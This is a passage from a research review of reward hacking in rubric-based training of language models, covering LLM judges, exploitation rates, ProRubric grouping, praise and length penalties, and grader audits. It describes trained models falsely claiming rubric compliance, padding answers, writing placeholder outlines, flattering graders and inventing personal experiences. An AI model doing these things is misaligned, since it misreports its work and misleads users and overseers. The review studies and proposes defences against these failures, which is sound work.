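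One question asked for a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, under a rule that occupied positions must be a minimum distance apart. The first model wrote that it had presented the count of arrangements, derived the distribution and clearly labelled each section. It added, "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and "The response meets the rubric criteria." The published excerpt contains no formula, and the claim about length was almost certainly false, because the judge accepted at most 8,192 tokens and 7,000 words usually need more. The judge still gave the answer full marks. The second model wrote out formulas for the distribution and stated the spacing rule, and the judge gave it 0.648.

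Once empty claims earn full marks, the rubric stops rewarding improvement. At step 600, 41.2% of the first model's groups had full marks for all eight answers to the question. The answers in those groups had the same rubric score, so the score couldn't train the model to write the missing derivations.

The table probably exaggerates the difference between the recipes. The judge regraded only 1.7% of the second model's answers, so that model's average could have fallen by at most about 0.017 under the new instructions. A keyword search can also miss claims in unfamiliar wording. Nobody regraded the first model's unflagged answers, so some of the first model's drop could come from the judge becoming stricter about everything.

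In a second test, which did not rely on the keyword search, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to 500 held-out science questions under similar rules. The second recipe still scored higher, but only by 0.735 to 0.682 with the 3-billion-parameter student and 0.829 to 0.815 with the 7-billion one. GPT-4o-mini may have missed some empty claims, since it was told to withdraw credit only when highly confident. The answers may also have come from a point in training when the students made empty claims less often. So there is good evidence that the Qwen judge rewarded empty claims, but it is much less certain how far the second recipe improves the answers.

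### Where the claims come from

The likely source of these claims is the teacher, which in the first recipe was told to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. *OPD Before RL* suggests that the teacher's answers may have mixed real content with claims of compliance, that the student learned both, and that rubric training then reinforced the claims. In the second recipe the student never copied a whole teacher answer, so it may have picked up fewer such claims.

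The bonus experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest why a head start would matter. On medical questions, their model took about 460 steps to begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise. When told to praise itself, the untrained model did so in 95% of attempts, so the delay came from how slowly the model discovered the habit during training. The habit also lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. It scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. The bonus was half a point per answer, so a milder bias might do less damage.

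Nobody has tested the imitation explanation directly, for example by deleting such claims from the teacher's answers before the student copies them. But in another run, where the teacher was told to give a complete answer and was not told to maximise the score, the student found a different shortcut. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote an outline with instructions to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and the judge gave the outline 30 points out of 30.

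By step 896, 42.6% of that student's answers had at least five bullet points starting with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". Regrading lowered the student's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The bullet-point rule can also catch legitimate advice, but the drop in score suggests that many of these answers were empty. Changing the teacher's instructions thus led the student to a different shortcut but did not fix the judge's weakness.

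Models can also learn to claim that their work meets the requirements without a rubric-aware teacher. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, on rubric rewards. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. When a schoolteacher asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, one version of the model followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised a joke and printed the whole set again.

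He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against "very verbose self-evaluation" and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than counts of how often the self-evaluation appeared before and after the change.

### Requiring quoted evidence

The regrading in *OPD Before RL* also required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The researchers then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. They kept the original weights. Under these rules, a model shouldn't earn the points for deriving the distribution just by saying that it has.

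Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the first model's average from 0.830 to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it only slightly further, to 0.404. The requirement to quote may still have helped, because a judge that has to find a supporting passage may read more carefully. The test can't show whether it did, since the judge received that requirement together with the instruction to ignore claims.

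A quotation shows that the answer contains a statement, but not that the statement is true. *OPD Before RL* also used the procedure only to regrade finished answers. If a developer used it as the training reward, the policy might learn to write short, quotable sentences that are wrong.

These results complicate the evidence from code, where comments claiming that a patch was complete barely affected a judge with a checklist. The Qwen judge also worked through a list of criteria, so a checklist isn't enough protection by itself. One difference is that the company in the code study wrote its comments in advance, whereas hundreds of training steps had selected for claims from the science model that the Qwen judge would accept. The Qwen judge also gave verdicts without explaining them.

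In the workplace research, self-promotion goes with better interview ratings, so an unsupported claim of completeness would be expected to raise a grade. The regrading supports this for one judge, though a cleaner test would add the claim to an unchanged answer. Unlike an interviewer, the judge had the whole answer and could have checked it for the derivation. Training also repeats the grading thousands of times with the same grader, each time reinforcing whatever raised the grade.

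### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

A model can also get undeserved credit without describing itself. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in training, then checked the judges' verdicts.

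Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (sum of w × N × J) / (sum of w × N)

For each question and criterion, w is the weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel members judge that the answer doesn't meet the criterion. Suppose a model gains new credits worth 10, 8, 5, 5 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects the 8-point credit and one of the 5-point credits. The exploitation rate is then (8 + 5)/30, or 43%.

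| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These rates are much higher than the weak judge's error rate on ordinary answers. Before training, the judge gave credit that most of the panel rejected in about 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts. The rates have different denominators, but the comparison shows why a developer shouldn't choose a training judge only by its accuracy on ordinary answers.

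The exploitation rate can rise because the model gains more undeserved credit or because it makes fewer real improvements. Under the weak judge, real improvement stopped. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, and the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the medical model's score reached 0.316.

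Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to the smallest model, although all three are small by current standards. Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, saw a similar pattern in newer models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini for training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, that model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

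Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below are invented and use the question about water.

| Type of error | Share | Example of undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks the answer to say that pH changes with temperature and is not always 7, but the answer says only that it changes |
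| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the fact that ionisation absorbs heat, but the answer says only that hot water ionises more |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for pH to be reported with the temperature, but the answer says only that temperature matters |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. The errors resemble those of an interviewer who assumes a job candidate is competent in every skill in the advertisement because the candidate mentioned them all. None of the three types is a response to boasting.

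Running a panel of three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Its movements closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking near the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores showed no sign of the peak.

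### Rubrics that favour a worse answer

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still favour the worse answer, if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained under the strong judge. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but the same frontier models without rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average ratings they gave without rubrics, from 1 to 7:

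| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. Since the points for inclusion add up, adding a relevant-sounding paragraph can gain credit and rarely loses any. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

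Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the model met more of the inclusion criteria on a question, its answer tended to contain more errors, but the share of its claims that were wrong stayed about the same. The number of errors apparently rose because the model made more claims. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline.

The rubric-free judges preferred the original model partly because of their instructions. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall score. They were also told to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That may be a sensible standard for medical advice, but judges whose instructions put less emphasis on length might have objected to it less. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the trained model's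 overall rating was 0.24 points below the original's.

A stronger training judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it was 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one.

### AI judges as the reference

All of these findings rely on AI judges to determine the correct grade for each answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal importance, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, not far above the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison can't show how well the panel grades answers from models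 trained to please a judge.

Panel members can make the same kinds of mistake as the judges they check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required a coding agent to combine similar tests. GPT-5.4 gave credit because the agent had combined some of them, even though repetitive tests remained. An undeserved credit counts towards the exploitation rate only if all three panel members reject it, so if one of them made this kind of mistake, the rate would be too low.

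The choice of reference can greatly change a measured rate. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) studied questions that the available evidence can't settle, where an honest answer has to say so. One model wrote dishonest answers designed to score well on 45 rubrics, and another decided which answers broke the rules. Changing only the setup of the deciding model, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, raised the measured rate of successful exploitation from 33.3% to 75.6%. A third setup gave 66.7%.

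The exact exploitation rates in medicine and science could therefore be quite different with another panel. The contrast between the weak and strong training judges is more trustworthy, because the same panel checked both.

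## Rubrics and rating procedures that credit substance

To make ratings reflect the work, employers have mostly either rewritten the rating scale or trained the raters, and training raters has generally worked better. Developers who grade with rubrics can also change how they combine the verdicts on separate criteria into a score. In a study of medical answers, changing how the verdicts were combined recovered over a third of the quality lost in rubric training, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

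### Anchored scales and rater training

In 1963, Smith and Kendall proposed rating scales that describe the behaviour expected at each level, instead of relying on words such as "good" or "excellent". On a thoroughness scale for model answers, a 5 might mean that the answer covers every part of the question, and a 2 that it covers only one. This gives the grader something to look for besides signs of effort.

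By the early 1980s, many comparisons of rating formats had found little benefit from redesigning the scale. Written descriptions may not be enough for some raters. They were not enough for the specialist handlers who rated how well dogs searched in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, which suggests that raters may also need to see and discuss examples of each level.

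Frame-of-reference training provides such examples. Trainees typically read the definition of each dimension, discuss what good and poor performance look like, rate a practice video, and then learn what score it should have received and why. In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt meta-analyzed the early studies of this and three other kinds of training. In *Rater training revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated that meta-analysis with over four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The size of the gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy.

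Training people to observe more closely, for example by taking notes, also seems to help. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* reports Woehr and Huffcutt's finding that, with this training, ratings were more accurate by 0.77 standard deviations and observations by 0.49. But few studies have tested this kind of training, and at least one was inconclusive.

Warning raters about halo is less useful. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, error training, both or neither, then had them rate videotaped people. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged. Raters can reduce halo just by giving less similar scores, even to someone who is good at several things.

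Telling an LLM judge to ignore tone resembles error training, while giving it sample answers with correct scores and explanations resembles frame-of-reference training. The workplace results suggest that the sample answers would work better, though an LLM judge may not respond to either method as people do.

### How cheap criteria pay for a missed one

A rubric can leave out something important, but it can also go wrong in how it adds up the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual reward, a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers then graded the model on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that HealthBench supplies for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear,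 and that were not used in training.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury its referral in verbose text.

A correct decision about urgency takes medical reasoning, while a reminder to drink fluids fits almost any answer. If a rubric gives both the same weight and adds up the points, a model that often gets the decision wrong can make up the lost points with reminders.

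Giving the important criteria more weight doesn't necessarily help. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an "Essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but in a weighted sum, omitting it only loses points. When the medical researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate ones, appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before.

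### Groups that count only when complete

The study's remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. In an emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The reward is

reward = (sum of W_k × S_k) / (sum of W_k)

Here W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and S_k is 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge reads a description of the group and gives a single verdict.

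In an invented example, a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a fever, and the rubric has five criteria worth 10 points in total.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care now | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains that fever can be dangerous at this age | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends regular feeds | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends light clothing | 2 | No | Yes |
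| Explains how to retake the temperature | 1 | No | Yes |

Under a weighted sum, the short answer earns 5 points and the long one 7, although the long one never advises taking the baby to a doctor. If the first two criteria form one group and the other three form another, each answer completes one group, so both earn 5 points. The rubric could also fail the second group for any answer that presents home care as sufficient. If the long answer does so, it earns nothing and the short answer scores higher.

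Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose the model recommends urgent care in 20% of its answers and, independently, explains the danger in 50%. Explaining the danger every time would raise the average reward by 0.10 under the sum but by only 0.05 under the groups, because the first group would usually still fail. If the model then recommended urgent care in 70% of answers, the average reward would rise by a further 0.15 under the sum and 0.25 under the groups.

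Before any training, the researchers measured the incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
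| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The first row measures overrewarding almost directly, because naming a condition or a test without discussing it adds little for the reader. Grouping removes the bonus for such mentions, and ProRubric's failure clauses lower the score for the needless test. But even ProRubric takes off only 2.2 points when the key recommendation is missing, so it is far from reliable at penalizing the worst omission.

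### What the recovery depended on

Training with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 without losing coverage, though this is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers also trained models with several variations on the reward:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
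| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. Length alone therefore can't explain most of the decline, although the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

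The all-or-nothing rule wasn't essential either. Partial credit for each group worked about as well, and so did showing the judge the original checklist and asking for one score from 1 to 10. None of these rewards gives separate credit for each criterion. For medical answers, a developer could get most of the benefit from a single overall score without building groups. In science, however, the overall score and grouping the original criteria each recovered at most 3.2 points on a similar measure, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

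The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the groups, whose points still add up. This explanation is doubtful, because the single-group version had no other groups to earn points from and still finished at 36.9. A more likely cause is that the judge rarely marked answers down for extra material, since they remained about three times as long as before training. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness to 34.2 under the sum and 43.1 under ProRubric. This result is encouraging but partly circular, since the physicians' criteria check nearly the same thing. The judge also often misapplied the new criterion, failing answers just for containing more detail.

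A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked better with ProRubric than with the sum. With β at 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. The rubric can also be used to choose answers for a model to imitate, instead of serving as a reward. A model trained on ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. With a larger model, however, imitation lowered the score on a difficult science test by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

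These figures come from an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). When judging without a rubric, both DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the sum. They disagreed about the model trained with ProRubric. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to it in 80% of the pairs it decided, and DeepSeek in 33%. The evidence that training on the sum makes answers worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that ProRubric makes them better.

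The harm also depends on the task. On writing tasks, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. On a test of research questions, where breadth is much of the goal, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum. Grouping is most useful when nothing else in the answer can make up for getting one decision wrong.

### Bans on praise and self-assessment

A rubric can also forbid particular displays. He and colleagues added a criterion against verbose self-evaluation. Moonshot AI's rubrics for its Kimi K2 model go further, forbidding opening compliments to the user or the question and any sentence explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. *Kimi K2* (2025) lists these rules but does not report a measured effect.

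Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, imposed a harsher penalty. An answer that praises the user's question in its first sentence, or praises itself anywhere, gets a reward of zero however good the rest is. They added this filter after finding that their model learned early in training to exploit particular criteria, and based it on patterns in answers with suspiciously high rewards. They report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no separate figures for its effect.

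The narrow filter catches "This is a great question" but not praise in the second sentence. It defines opening praise as compliments to the question, not to the person, so "You've clearly thought hard about this" might pass. Since training reinforces whatever still earns a reward, a model could learn to flatter later in the response or to praise the person, rather than stop flattering.

Giving a zero to any answer that opens with praise can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If a model opens 90% of its answers with praise and training compares eight answers at a time, all eight will score zero in 43% of groups, so the scores won't show which answer was best. Similarly, in the single-group version of ProRubric, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers received identical rewards. Subtracting a fixed amount for praise, or deleting the praise before grading, would preserve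 the score differences that come from the rest of the answer.

Moonshot AI's rules also discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and its rubrics favour a single clear answer. The company warns that the model may therefore overstate its certainty. An unjustified "I double-checked this" and an honest "I haven't checked this" are both remarks about the answer, but only the first claims undeserved credit. A better rule would forbid unsupported praise and allow accurate statements of doubt.

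### Penalties for length

Developers also limit length directly. Moonshot AI sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, then cuts off and penalises answers that exceed it. It reports that this makes answers more concise but gives no figure for the effect on quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that recent evaluations of leading models on HealthBench also penalise longer answers.

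A length penalty that starts at a high threshold does not discourage padding in answers below it. The medical models in that study already lost reward for answers over 4,096 tokens, whether they trained on the sum or on ProRubric. Answers under the sum averaged 11,700 characters, which is probably below that threshold. A stricter limit can remove useful material along with the padding. Halving the limit lowered coverage from 32.1 to 30.4.

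Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on prompts with detailed instructions, using criteria written by experts. The model's average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became 33% shorter. The researchers also used those 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain in score may be slightly inflated. The type of criteria probably matters, since a rubric that checks whether an answer followed specific instructions gives less credit for extra advice than one that counts how many relevant things the answer mentions.

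Some reward models already favour concise answers, so a developer should test the grader before adding a penalty.

### Blinding, separate tone scores and checks

Some signals come from how an answer is presented to graders rather than from its text. Voters on compar:IA were much less likely to choose an answer when it appeared all at once, so showing every answer at the same pace would remove one source of bias. A developer could also hide waiting times and displays of "thinking" when they are irrelevant to the question.

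It is sensible to remove an agent's statement that its patch is excellent, which isn't evidence, but keep the log showing that a test passed. Hiding the whole process would go too far, since a model in one of the coding studies chose working patches less often without the record of the work. Blinding can't remove a cheerful tone or needless paragraphs from the answer itself.

Scoring tone separately lets a developer reward warmth without treating it as evidence of accuracy. Moonshot AI's rubrics have separate headings for clarity, conversational engagement, and an objective manner free of unwarranted flattery. But the model that grades the answers weighs all the rubrics together when it ranks them, so a pleasant tone could still compensate for a mistake. Huang and colleagues describe a veto, in which failing a critical criterion cancels the rewards from all the others. A simple version for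 factual questions would be

grade = correctness × (0.9 + 0.1 × tone)

Here correctness is 0 or 1, and tone runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scores 0 however warm it is, and a correct answer scores between 0.9 and 1. This works only if tone doesn't affect the correctness verdict, which is a reason to request that verdict in a separate call.

Separate scores also show conflicts between warmth and other goals. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on creativity and empathy rubrics, it lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on an emotional intelligence test by 2.2 points. When they trained on instructions first and on creative and social tasks later, the final model gained 6.2 points on the emotional intelligence test and lost 1.9 points on one of the instruction-following tests, so most of the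 conflict was avoidable.

The most direct way to stop rewarding unsupported claims is to let the grader check them. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI used code to check requirements such as length, and a separate check to catch false claims that an instruction had been followed. It also trained a judge to find factual statements that the available material didn't support. Running code and requiring quoted evidence, as in *OPD Before RL*, serve the same purpose. These checks test whether claims are true, but an answer about a baby's fever can still bury the urgent advice under thousands of characters of true statements.

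### New signals in place of the old

Given time, a model can find the gaps in any fixed rubric, so *CARE* (2026) updates rubrics during training. It looks for answers that are substantially worse than a reference answer with a similar rubric score. The researchers then rewrite the criterion that the model exploited, or add a new one if the rubric didn't cover the behaviour. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such flaws before training begins. Yang and colleagues instead drop some criteria at random at every step, so that the model can't keep optimising for exactly the same list.

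A rubric written to remove one artificial style can encourage another. Huang and colleagues wanted their model to sound less formulaic, so one of their style rubrics rewarded a plain, authentic voice with concrete physical details. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model responded that it had no personal experiences and offered to help the user explore the question. The trained model described the third day of its solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with trembling legs and numb fingers. This is only one example, and the prompt may have invited a story, but a grader looking for authenticity could easily reward an account of an experience the model never had.

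## How to audit a grader for bias toward display

Before training a model on a grader's grades, a developer can run a basic test of whether the grader overrewards enthusiasm: make answers of known quality more enthusiastic and see whether their grades rise. Changing only the enthusiasm is hard because the language models that usually write the edits tend to make other changes too.

### The edit test step by step

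The first step is to collect outputs of known quality, such as patches that failed all their tests or essays with agreed human scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used answers to instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The developer can then see whether a signal of effort or enthusiasm makes the grader pass work that failed.

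Next, a language model is told to add one signal to each output and change nothing else. The developer then checks that the content is the same. For code, the developer reruns the tests. For a written answer, they list the facts, recommendations and caveats in both versions and discard the pair if the lists differ. Someone should also read a sample of the pairs, since a model that checks the edits may miss the same errors as the model that made them.

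The grader then scores each version separately, using the prompt and settings it will have in training, with no hint that another version exists. If it compares answers instead, it should be given each pair in both orders. Pombal and colleagues did this and counted a pair as a tie when the two orders gave different winners. The average difference between the edited and unedited versions is a first estimate of c, the effect of the signal at fixed quality.

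An enthusiastic rewrite may score higher than the original partly because it was rewritten, so the test needs a neutral paraphrase by the same model as a control. Suppose the original answers average 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 1, the neutral paraphrases 0.65, and the enthusiastic versions 0.70. The enthusiastic versions score 0.08 higher than the originals, but 0.03 of that comes from rewriting, so the bonus for enthusiasm is 0.05.

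The edits should also run in both directions, adding the signal to answers that lack it and removing it from answers that have it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to check explanations of why a reward model had scored one answer above another. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations for one reward model, adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its reward 46% of the time. Only 36% of the explanations also passed the reverse test, in which removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer had to lower its reward. Over a fifth of the explanations that passed the first test therefore failed the second.

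The model that writes the edits should not be related to the judge. Pombal and colleagues found that many judges were more likely to overlook a failure in their own output than in an unrelated model's. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures. That ratio compares two small error rates, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. On the instruction-following test, its ratio was only 1.5 and could easily have been due to chance. Still, a judge that favours its own family's writing could reward an edit for its wording. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models can also favour the styles of particular models.

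### How a second rewrite removes the traces of the first

A model that rewrites an answer often corrects its typos and tidies its grammar, even when told to change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how misleading this can be by testing a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with the other kind of letter, and rewrite it again to change it back. A reward model gave one review these scores:

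| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both. In general,

enthusiastic rewrite − plain original = effect of enthusiasm + (traces of rewriting − quirks of the original)

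enthusiastic rewrite − plain rewrite of it = effect of enthusiasm + (traces of rewriting − traces of rewriting)

In the second line, the traces cancel on average. The plain rewrite keeps the original's tone and carries the rewriter's traces, so it can serve as the neutral paraphrase. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60, so a test with a few hundred answers should be very cheap.

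The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter has to leave the same traces in both directions, and those traces have to change the grader's score by the same amount whether or not the signal is present. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter cuts a useful tip whenever it removes enthusiasm but never adds one when it adds enthusiasm. The plain version would then be slightly worse, and the audit would overstate the grader's preference for enthusiasm. Even with a second rewrite, the audit still needs a check that the content is the same.

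### How many pairs to grade

Suppose a developer grades 200 pairs on a scale of 0 to 1, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average difference is

0.2/√200 = 0.014

An audit has an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level if the true shift is about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed for 80% of such experiments to reach it. With 200 pairs, an audit can therefore detect a shift of about 0.04. Detecting a shift of 0.02 takes about four times as many pairs, or nearly 800.

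An audit is more likely to detect this bias if the judge gives scores than if it only picks a winner. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.04 means that the edited version scores higher in about 58% of pairs. With 200 pairs, an audit would detect that preference about 61% of the time from the judge's picks, compared with 80% from its scores.

Testing many signals also raises the risk of false alarms. With ten harmless signals, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. Dividing the significance level by ten solves this, but it raises the smallest detectable shift to about 0.05.

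A grader may be biased even if the measured shift is near zero. If the average shift is 0.01, the 95% confidence interval extends to almost 0.04. A bonus of that size could matter in training because methods that rescale rewards within a group of answers can turn a tiny score difference into a strong incentive.

### Five features and an attempted repair

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is the fullest published example of such an audit. It tested length, list structure, jargon and vagueness in the same way as flattery, using pairs made with the RATE method. The researchers then retrained the study's four reward models to penalize each feature. The last column shows how retraining changed the percentage of pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority.

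| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in disagreement, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About half the time | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

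For vagueness and jargon, the models originally disagreed with the majority more than half the time. The models may be overrewarding a display of expertise in both cases, because an answer that touches on many topics or uses technical vocabulary looks knowledgeable. The preference for jargon may have started in the training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, and the models seem to have learned a stronger preference than the data justified.

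The researchers retrained the models on pairs in which neither answer originally had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, then trained the model to prefer the unchanged one. This took 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature and barely changed scores on a general test of reward models. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are distinguishable from zero. The models had not favored flattery or list structure more than people do, and retraining made them favor both less than people do, so a developer should measure a bias before trying to correct it.

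The human votes are a weak standard for some features. On length and flattery, the voters agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance, so a grader's disagreement with the majority is only weak evidence of error. For vagueness, the researchers cast the votes themselves because the questions required expertise.

It may be possible to reduce a grader's bias without retraining it. *One Bias After Another* reports that a simple adjustment inside a reward model, using few labelled examples, reduced some biases without making its rewards less accurate overall. The adjustment did not work well on other biases.

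### Statistical adjustment and its main weakness

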